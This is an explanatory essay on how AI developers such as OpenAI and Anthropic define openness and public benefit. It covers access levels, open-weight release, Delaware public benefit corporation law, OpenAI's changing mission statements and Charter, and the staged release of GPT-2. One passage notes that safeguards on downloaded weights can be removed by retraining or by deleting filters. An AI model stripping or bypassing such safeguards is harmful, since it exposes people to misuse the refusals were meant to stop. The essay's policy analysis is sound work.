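# How AI developers define openness and public benefit, and how those definitions constrain release decisions

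## What can be released, and what legal weight the words carry

Companies that build artificial intelligence often describe themselves as open or as working for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI put openness in its name in 2015, Meta has called its Llama models open source, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a public purpose in its certificate of incorporation. The same words appear in charters, licences and statutes, and they come up whenever a company makes a release decision, which is a choice about who may use a model, in what form, when and on what terms. Whether the words change that decision or only justify it afterwards depends on what there is to release and on who, if anyone, can sue when a company ignores its own text.

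### The parts of a model

A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, determine most of what it can do. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Developers can also release the training code, which prepares the data and runs the learning; the training data; and documentation, such as technical papers and test results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) groups these parts by what outsiders can do with them. Weights, or a way to query them, let people use and probe the model. Test results and a record of where the data came from help people judge its risks, and the training code and settings help them rebuild it. The groups overlap, since nobody can rebuild a model exactly without its data. Developers also have different reasons for withholding each part, such as copyright, consent and privacy for the data, and competition and fear of misuse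 for the code.

The weights are the valuable part of a model. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A person who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending for free, while a person who has only the code and the data still has to pay for training. A company can therefore publish a lot about a model but withhold the weights, or release the weights and little else. Most models that people call open source follow the second pattern, in which the developer publishes the weights but neither the training code nor the data. These are more accurately called open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, but the licence determines what they are allowed to do with them.

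### From internal use to free download

Solaiman laid out six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven. Five levels are enough to classify the models of late 2026.

1. Internal use: only the developer's own staff can run the model. In October 2026 OpenAI, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published a large batch of results from an "internal frontier model" that it had not released. By late November the collection held 730 manuscripts, mostly the work of a model that was still not public, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026).
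2. Restricted access: the developer vets each user. Claude Mythos 5.2 goes to organisations that apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, as Anthropic explained in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
3. General access through a service: customers can use the model, but only on machines that the developer or a partner runs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers GPT-6.2 Astra this way, through ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and an API (an interface through which other companies' software can send requests to the model).
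4. Open weights: anyone can download the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, is an example.
5. Fully open: anyone can download the weights, the code and the data, and do as they like with them. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, is the usual example.

OpenAI has models at three of these steps, so it helps to ask which model a claim to openness concerns. Anthropic offers the same underlying model at two steps, as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology that let Anthropic offer it to all users.

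A developer can also release a system in stages and watch for harm between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to a limited set of organisations first, with paying ChatGPT users and the API to follow "over the coming days". Solaiman thought that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks, and sometimes years. A few days may be enough to catch a technical fault, but probably not to learn much about misuse.

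### Why nobody can take weights back

When a developer offers a model as a service, every request passes through machines the developer controls. The developer can log and filter requests, limit how many each user sends, close accounts, fix a flaw for everyone at once or switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the idea of controlling access this way to the researcher Toby Shevlane, who called it structured access. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains...* that Anthropic withdrew earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, then released newer versions of both.

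No directive can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Once the weights are on a public site, people copy them to their own disks and to other sites, and they no longer need the developer's machines to run the model. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still take the file down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find another copy. The developer can offer a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone who has the file can also remove the safeguards, either by retraining the model on harmful examples until it stops refusing or by deleting the code that filters its answers.

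Developers don't always control when a model's weights become public. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman notes that they leaked twelve days after the hosted release.

The difference between open and closed models is slightly smaller than it looks. Large models need expensive hardware, so many people who can download one cannot run it. A closed model may also not stay closed, because someone could steal its weights, although no such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Some users also want a model that cannot be withdrawn. A hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps its patient records in the building, and the developer cannot cancel the service.

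A board that withholds weights this year can publish them next year, but it can't undo publication. This is an argument for waiting. However, open weights let people with little money adapt a model to a minority language or to local medical practice, and those people go without while the board waits.

### The four freedoms, and why a model strains them

"Open" came to AI from software, where it has a settled test. People who receive open source software have four freedoms: they may use it however they like, study its workings, modify it, and share copies of either the original or their own version. OpenForum Europe, in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, insists that the answer to this test is yes or no, and that talk of gradients would undermine it. That is a direct objection to scales like Solaiman's. But the two seem to serve different needs, since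 a scale helps people see how much control a developer keeps, while the yes-or-no test tells them their rights before they build a business on an AI system.

In software, the freedoms depend on source code. Programmers wrote it, other programmers can read it, and a computer can rebuild the working program from it. The software definition therefore requires developers to supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. A trained model contains nothing quite like this, only billions of numbers that no person chose. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts the Linux kernel, which people wrote line by line and can rebuild reliably, with language models, whose training even their creators struggle to repeat.

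With the weights and a permissive licence, a person can use and share the model, and can modify it to some extent by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Studying it is harder. To find out where a bias came from, they would want to see the training data, or at least a careful description of it. To remove something the model learned, they may have to train it again, which requires the training code. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the software definition, kept the same four freedoms in its Open Source AI Definition but had to decide anew what a developer must provide.

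Open source licences work because copyright covers source code, so anyone who copies the code outside the licence infringes. Whether copyright also covers model weights is unsettled. The Open Source Initiative takes no side, so its definition requires approved "terms" for the weights but approved "licenses" for the code.

### Who can enforce what

Developers make every decision about how openly to release their own products, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes in arguing that regulators should make some of those decisions instead. As long as developers decide, an outsider who wants a different decision needs a text that binds the developer and a person with the legal right to enforce it.

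On paper, a charity's stated purpose carries the most legal weight of any such text. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. In American law, the state attorney general can investigate and sue if they do not, but the public the charity is supposed to serve usually cannot. Enforcement therefore depends on one official, who has wide discretion and many other duties.

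A licence is a permission that the developer gives to users, and the developer can sue a user who breaks its conditions. It does not oblige the developer to release the next model.

A published principle, such as a promise on a company's website, usually gives nobody a right to sue, and the company can usually rewrite it. However, a consumer regulator may treat a false promise to customers as deception, and a promise that the company copies into a contract binds it like any other term.

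Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form between a charity and an ordinary company. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, PBCs are governed by §§ 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code. A PBC is a for-profit corporation that must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation (§ 362(a)). Section 362(b) defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some group of people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. "Publishing every model" and "keeping dangerous models out of public hands" would probably both qualify.

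Under § 365(a), the core of the law, directors must run the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the certificate. The section does not rank these interests or set their weights.

Directors get generous protection. Under § 365(b), they owe no duty to the people who are meant to benefit. To meet their duties to the stockholders and the company, they need only make a balancing decision that is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under § 365(c), owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Where there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that spare directors from paying damages, unless the certificate provides otherwise.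 A plaintiff who won would more likely get a court order than damages from a director.

Under § 367, stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. On a plain reading, this bars suits by customers, employees, and even an attorney general who holds no stock. Outsiders may also learn little about the company's public benefit, because it must report on that benefit at least every two years but only to stockholders, unless its certificate or bylaws require publication (§ 366).

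These sections also do not make the purpose clause harder to amend than any other part of the certificate. Delaware's legislature did not change them in 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists three changes, to §§ 242, 275 and 312, all outside the PBC rules.

### One board, four texts

Suppose a Delaware company called Larkfield earns $900 million a year from its language model through an API. Universities and small firms are asking for the weights, and the board has to vote on whether to release them. Larkfield's testers report that the model refuses to help with attacks on power grids, but that a few hours of retraining on harmful examples removes the refusal. If Larkfield publishes the weights, rivals will host the model cheaply and most of the revenue will disappear.

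If Larkfield is a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, the revenue matters only as a means to that end. The directors may publish the weights because wide access helps people, or withhold them because blackouts hurt people, and an attorney general would struggle to show that either choice strayed from the purpose. That purpose does not allow them to withhold the weights to enrich insiders. But a charity with a narrower purpose, such as "to publish the weights of every model it trains," must publish them or go through the legal process of changing that purpose.

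If Larkfield were a PBC with the same broad purpose, the law would require its board to balance stockholders' interests with those of the public, but would neither require nor forbid publication. Its main effect would be to let the directors give up $900 million a year for the public benefit without arguing that stockholders would gain in the long run, as directors of an ordinary company would have to. The directors could also keep the weights and the revenue, and justify that decision by citing the power grid.

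The vote is easier to challenge on procedure than on substance. A challenge could succeed if the directors never saw the testers' report, or if one of them owned a hosting firm that stood to profit. An informed board would also ask about marginal risk, the danger the release adds beyond what people can already do with other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this is hard to estimate, and that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even when each one looks acceptable.

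Suppose Larkfield is worth $40 billion. While it is private, stockholders need $800 million in shares, or 2% of the company, to challenge the balancing in court. Once it is listed, they need only $2 million, or 0.005%. Far more stockholders could then bring a case, but it would be no easier to win.

If Larkfield built its model on another developer's weights, that developer's licence might forbid the release or attach conditions to it. Otherwise, a licence does not settle whether Larkfield should publish. If the board does publish, it would try to contain the risk through its own licence. But Larkfield cannot ban attacks on power grids and also offer the model on open source terms, because the Open Source Initiative's first freedom is to use the system "for any purpose". A ban would be unlikely to deter attackers. It would let Larkfield sue them for breach of contract or copyright infringement,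 but Larkfield would have to find them first, and copyright may not cover the model.

Last, suppose Larkfield has only a line on its website, "We share our models with the world." The board can vote to withhold the weights and delete the line the same day. Researchers will complain and some staff may leave, but in most cases nobody can sue.

Real companies often have several of these texts at once, and together they can constrain a company more than any one of them would alone. If a charity has the power to appoint and direct Larkfield's board, an arrangement called nonprofit control, the attorney general still cannot sue over how the PBC balanced its interests, but she can ask whether the charity is using that power for its charitable purpose.

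## OpenAI's founding documents: what "open" and "benefit" meant from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, so its stated purpose was the kind that carries the most legal weight. It has described that purpose in a certificate of incorporation, a launch announcement, an application for tax exemption, nine annual tax returns, a Charter and a list of principles from April 2026. At first OpenAI wrote about sharing research and software, then about sharing the benefits of AI, and most recently about giving people access to its services.

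### Two texts from one week

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015, three days before it publicly announced itself. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it used to register as a charity in California, includes a copy. Under Article Third, the corporation's specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Under the clause on openness, it "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable."

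That promise is weak because "seek to" only obliges the directors to try, and the certificate doesn't define "when applicable". The phrase could mean whenever there is software to release, or only when a release would help the public, and the directors decide which. The certificate's limits on private gain are much firmer. The corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person", and Article Fifth dedicates its property irrevocably to its charitable purposes. An attorney general would have had a better case against directors who enriched insiders than against directors who kept a model closed.

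On 11 December 2015, Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, announced the new laboratory. OpenAI (2015) said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a financial return. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The announcement did not require researchers to publish, and it did not mention model weights. That omission mattered less in 2015 than it would now, because other laboratories could often rebuild a model from a paper and its code.

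OpenAI has since removed the word "safely" from its 2015 announcement. The version on its site says the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", but Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), which copied the text on the day it came out, has "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) took the same longer wording from OpenAI's website a day later. It is unclear when or why OpenAI cut the word. The cut is odd, since "safely" is the best evidence in the announcement that OpenAI never meant to distribute everything regardless of risk.

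### What the founders told each other

From the start, the founders had expected to hold some things back. In June 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed to Elon Musk "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. On 20 November, Altman described a stricter plan in an email that OpenAI (2024) published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule.

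The bylaws that took effect on 4 January 2016 contain no such clause. They have detailed rules on quorums, committees and grants, but nothing on releasing technology. The clause would have dealt with release decisions more directly than anything in the certificate and would have made releases harder. The bylaws also made the directors the corporation's only members and gave the members the vote on any change to the certificate, so nobody outside the board could vote on its wording.

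Altman was less guarded in public. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex blog post critical of the plan, quotes an interview he and Musk gave the journalist Steven Levy at the launch. Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it would, "but it will just be open source and useable by everyone". He added that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked whether this would empower a Dr. Evil, Musk called it an excellent question and said the founders had debated it.

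On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the same blog post. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

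Sutskever replied by summarizing the post's worry about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves too quickly for anyone to react. If that happens, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He therefore thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. "The Open in openAI means that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI", he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes".

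Musk answered five minutes later with one word, "Yup". Altman and Brockman had copies, but the published exchange contains no reply from either.

OpenAI (2024) responded to Musk's lawsuit that March by quoting the definition and the "Yup" as evidence that Musk knew the mission did not imply open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. The email does show that. But in the main text of its response, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the brackets, leaving out that in early 2016 it was sharing its science partly to attract researchers, who generally want to publish.

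Brockman came closer to saying this candidly in public in March 2016, when he drafted answers for a fact checker at *Wired*. He wrote that giving research away seemed best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would still give away all the benefits of its research. Musk approved the draft.

### What OpenAI told the tax authorities

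OpenAI applied for tax exemption on 1 September 2016, eight months after Sutskever's email. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press report, quotes several passages from the application, and none of them includes his reservation. OpenAI told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", and that it would share its software "under open source software licenses". It also said it had no plans to help develop commercial products and expected no joint ventures with for-profit companies. The IRS granted the exemption on 3 November.

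These promises are much plainer than the one in the certificate, but they describe what OpenAI planned, and a charity may change its plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who specialises in nonprofits, thought the application looked typical. He said a charity must report changes to its plans on its annual tax returns, as OpenAI had done. OpenAI also told the IRS that it would keep ownership of the intellectual property it developed. That is compatible with open source licences, under which authors normally keep their copyright, but it left the charity with property it could later decline to share.

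OpenAI's annual tax returns include a mission statement, which the IRS can use to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026). In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison extracted the statements for 2016 to 2024, which have six different wordings.

| Return for | Mission line |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | Benefit "humanity as a whole", with no need for a financial return; help the world build safe AI; spread its benefits widely and evenly; "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
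| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the sentence on building AI in a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | It will now develop and deploy safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world build it |
| 2022 and 2023 | It adds the word "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It drops everything except a new sentence, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

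OpenAI removed the sentence on open sharing first. It still used the sentence when it registered in California in August 2017, but left it out of its return for 2018, the year it announced in its Charter that it expected to publish less.

The phrase about financial return lasted much longer. OpenAI's *Our structure* dates the for-profit subsidiary to 2019, but the charity kept describing itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in every return up to the one for 2023. The phrase evidently did not stop the charity from building a business. The charity dropped it only in the return for 2024 (OpenAI, 2025), which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the company announced its new structure as a public benefit corporation.

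The last change, in 2024, drew the most attention. OpenAI removed not only the word "safely" but every mention of safety, the even distribution of benefits, and independence from financial return. Some of the coverage got the history slightly wrong. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) says that "safely" had been in every earlier return, but its own list shows that OpenAI added the word only in the return for 2022, although all the earlier returns mention "safe AI technology". The list also has six wordings, which means five changes rather than the six in the title.

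### The pledge and the money that came

The 2015 announcement named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon Web Services. Together they had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

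By OpenAI's count in 2024, the charity had raised roughly $135 million, about 13 or 14 percent of the amount pledged. Less than $45 million came from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The figure for Musk in the later lawsuit is about $38 million. Altman also lent the charity $10 million in its first year.

The bylaws gave donors no say over releases. The corporation kept "complete control and discretion" over every contribution unless the board resolved otherwise in a particular case. One issue in Musk's lawsuit was whether his gifts nevertheless came with conditions.

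OpenAI has attributed most of its later changes to a shortage of money. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that the company should go from 600 specialised processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. If the real cost came near that ceiling, the full $1 billion would have paid for only about a tenth of it. OpenAI says it had realised by then that it would need billions of dollars a year, more than anyone thought a charity could raise. That is a good reason to seek investors, but it explains less about why a company should stop publishing, unless the investors expect to earn their money back from models that competitors cannot copy.

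### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. The company describes the Charter as the principles it uses to carry out its mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The word "open" appears only in the company's name.

The section headed "Broadly distributed benefits" covers how AGI is used after it is built. OpenAI commits to use any influence it has over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It could keep that commitment by publishing the weights or by running AGI on its own machines and distributing the proceeds. This is a more formal version of Sutskever's definition, in which everyone shares the benefits but the company decides who gets access to the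 science.

The same section contains the Charter's best-known sentence, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put another person's interests before one's own, as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. The child, or someone acting for her, can take the trustee to court. Humanity has no such representative, except insofar as an attorney general supervises the charity. Altman had put the idea more casually in an interview the year before, saying that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole", according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. The Charter's version is a little weaker. "Primary" leaves room for other duties, and in the next sentence OpenAI anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources" and promises only to minimise, not to avoid, conflicts of interest among its employees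 and stakeholders.

OpenAI's most unusual commitment is to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this commitment because it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions.

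Suppose a rival laboratory has a 60% chance of building AGI in the next 18 months. OpenAI would have to estimate that chance from outside the laboratory and decide whether the rival's values and safety work were good enough, when a "yes" would end OpenAI's own main business. It would then have to agree terms with the rival, since the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements. A company that wanted to keep competing could probably find a reason to do so at any of these points. Still, the promise is specific enough that breaking it would be embarrassing, while "benefits all of humanity" is too vague for that.

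The last clause, the important one for release decisions, commits OpenAI to providing "public goods" that help society prepare for AGI. In 2018 these included publishing most of its AI research, but OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI was telling the public roughly what Sutskever had told Musk by email two years and three months earlier. Ten months later, it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2.

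The clause gives only safety and security as reasons for publishing less, not competition, so the Charter offers a standard for judging later decisions to withhold a model. Sutskever's later remarks are hard to reconcile with that standard. In a talk summarised in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he argued that releasing powerful future models as open source would be irresponsible, though he granted that openness prevents power from being concentrated among those who build AI. But he also thought that the capabilities of the time were "not that high", in the summary's words, and OpenAI had already closed its models. If he was right about the capabilities, danger is unlikely to have been the only reason for closing them.

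### "Our principles", 2026

On 26 April 2026 Altman, by then chief executive, published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which sets out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Its mission line is the same as in the Charter. It describes a choice between a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". OpenAI prefers the second, and wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible."

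"Democratization" means giving everyone access to AI and making key decisions about AI through democratic processes, rather than leaving them to AI laboratories alone. Altman names no process, vote or body that could overrule OpenAI, so democratic decision-making remains an aspiration. He spells out what access means in the principles that follow. Empowerment means that people can accomplish increasingly valuable tasks "with our services", and universal prosperity depends on easy-to-use AI systems with a lot of computing power.

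This is access through a service, so anyone with a ChatGPT account already has it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* objects that Altman never presents a range of competing providers as the alternative to concentrated power. By his account, OpenAI can be the world's central AI supplier and still call the result decentralised. The objection seems right, because millions of people may gain abilities from a service while one company keeps the power to set its price and rules. Altman would reply, also correctly, that a free service reaches far more people than a downloadable model that most of them lack the hardware to run.

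Several of the Charter's commitments have no counterpart in the principles:

- the primary fiduciary duty to humanity, and the promise to minimise conflicts of interest;
- the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it;
- the commitment to provide public goods, including published research on AI and on safety, policy and standards;
- the statement that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build beneficial AGI.

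Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, singles out the second of these and contrasts it with Altman's remark that OpenAI is now "a much larger force in the world". The closest equivalent in the new text is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That work could involve a pause, but nothing specific would trigger it, and OpenAI would not be helping a rival to finish first.

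Openness is now barely mentioned. The phrase "open-source" occurs once, about other people's software that AI could help to secure. Altman mentions weights only to recall that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing those of GPT-2, a worry he now calls "misplaced". He takes this as a lesson in releasing systems gradually and learning from how people use them, not in publishing more weights.

None of this formally repealed the Charter, which was on OpenAI's site when the principles appeared and was still there on 16 August 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, lists the whole Charter, including the stop-and-assist promise, among the commitments that survived the changes of 2025. So OpenAI now has two statements of principle, which differ on what it would do if a safer rival pulled ahead. In the new one, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how,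 and why our operating principles change", but he does not mention the Charter or explain how the two fit together.

### A retreat, or the same goal by other means

Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, sees the shortened mission statement as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He also argues that if neither the foundation nor the company mentions safety in its mission, it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it.

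In a statement that Gioino quotes, OpenAI answers that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity". OpenAI (2025) made the same argument in a letter to California's attorney general, describing nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". On this view, the mission reaches the public through products that people use every day, many of them free. Partnerships and investors pay for those products.

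OpenAI's position on openness is stronger than its critics often allow. The certificate included the qualifier "when applicable", the announcement included "safely", and the founders were discussing what to withhold before the company existed. No founding text obliged OpenAI to publish the weights of an advanced model. But outsiders had no access to those discussions. Altman had assured them that everything would be available to everyone, and the application to the IRS described sharing research as central to the mission, so they could reasonably have expected more openness than the founders privately intended.

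The critics have a stronger case about money. Neither the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" nor the statement that OpenAI did not plan to develop commercial products is qualified by "when applicable". The later business counts as a new means to the old goal only if independence from profit was also a means. In 2015 the founders presented that independence as the reason to trust them, writing that because they were free from financial obligations, they could "better focus on a positive human impact".

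Benefiting humanity is such a broad goal that OpenAI could change almost any of its methods and still keep it, so keeping it is poor evidence that nothing important has changed. Only the narrower statements about licences, publication, profit and rivals might have ruled anything out, and of these only the Charter's remain in force. Outsiders also have trouble checking whether OpenAI is pursuing the broad goal. Not For Private Gain (2026) tried to assess this in September 2026 and reported that much of the relevant information was not public.

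## OpenAI's release decisions, from GPT-2 to its open-weight models

When OpenAI withheld most of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it quoted the statement in its Charter that it expected to publish less. It has had to decide how much to release of each major model since, and some of the reasons it has given for those decisions are not in the Charter.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs in the same style, though getting a good result often took a few tries, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

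OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version of GPT-2, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped that only a few would at first, which would give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

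The plan to release the rest in stages came later. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted "staged release" in May, when it published the second version, and MIT Technology Review described this as a change of stance. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* as if the company had chosen staged release from the start.

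| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing unreleased models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

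### What partners and imitators found

OpenAI arranged for four outside research groups to study the larger versions of GPT-2 before releasing them to the public. Their findings were not very reassuring. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got it to produce propaganda for each ideology.

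OpenAI treated the small rise in credibility score, from 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to 6.91 for the full model, as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning is fair to a point, but OpenAI had itself published the smaller version three months earlier. If a developer always compares a model with its own previous release, small increases can add up to a large one.

OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. If the error rate were the same for human and machine text, a 95% accurate detector would wrongly flag 50,000 of a million posts by real people, while a 99.9% accurate one would flag 1,000.

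The main reason for release was that OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. Its staff monitored public forums and saw people discuss spam and phishing, but found nobody with much ability to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method would miss skilled criminals and governments, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

Meanwhile, other people were building their own versions of GPT-2. Shevlane interviewed several of them for *Artefacts of Intelligence*. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study how to detect it. They withheld the largest version from the public until September, but sent it to researchers who emailed them, after looking up each researcher's name on Google.

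Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's head of policy, Jack Clark, explained the risks to him and did not quite succeed. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe, told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. What mattered, he said, was the norm that a laboratory could take its time, because later systems would be far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private. (It also turned out to be a good deal worse than the original.)

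Others released models of similar size while OpenAI was still withholding its largest. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published *OpenGPT-2*, a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 made by two master's students at Brown University who had no previous experience in language modelling. Google provided the computing, which the team estimated cost about $50,000. The software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September.

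Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success because it delayed by four to seven months the point at which a malicious user could download a model comparable to the full GPT-2. By November, similar models had spread enough that withholding GPT-2 kept little from anyone, and a senior OpenAI employee admitted to Shevlane that this spread contributed to the decision to publish it that month.

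### Precaution, publicity and hindsight

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking attention. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised the academic reaction as largely negative. The critics held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to generate media hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the move a publicity stunt. The launch added to the suspicion because journalists saw the results early, under an embargo, while one researcher quoted by The Next Web knew of no researchers who had seen the large model. The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-2, but faulted it for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

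CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people who worked on AI policy were less critical and largely welcomed the attempt to start a norm, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

Shevlane's interviews suggest that the critics were partly right. OpenAI's staff had worried about the model since 2018, and some had urged colleagues not to release it before that year's American midterm elections. But the senior employee said OpenAI also withheld it as "a symbolic thing", to show that a laboratory could depart from the default of publishing everything. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Google researchers had just mentioned generating long, realistic articles and it wanted to frame the subject first. The staff had good reason to describe their motives favorably, but by their account OpenAI did want attention, though apparently more for a new publishing norm than for a product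 it could sell.

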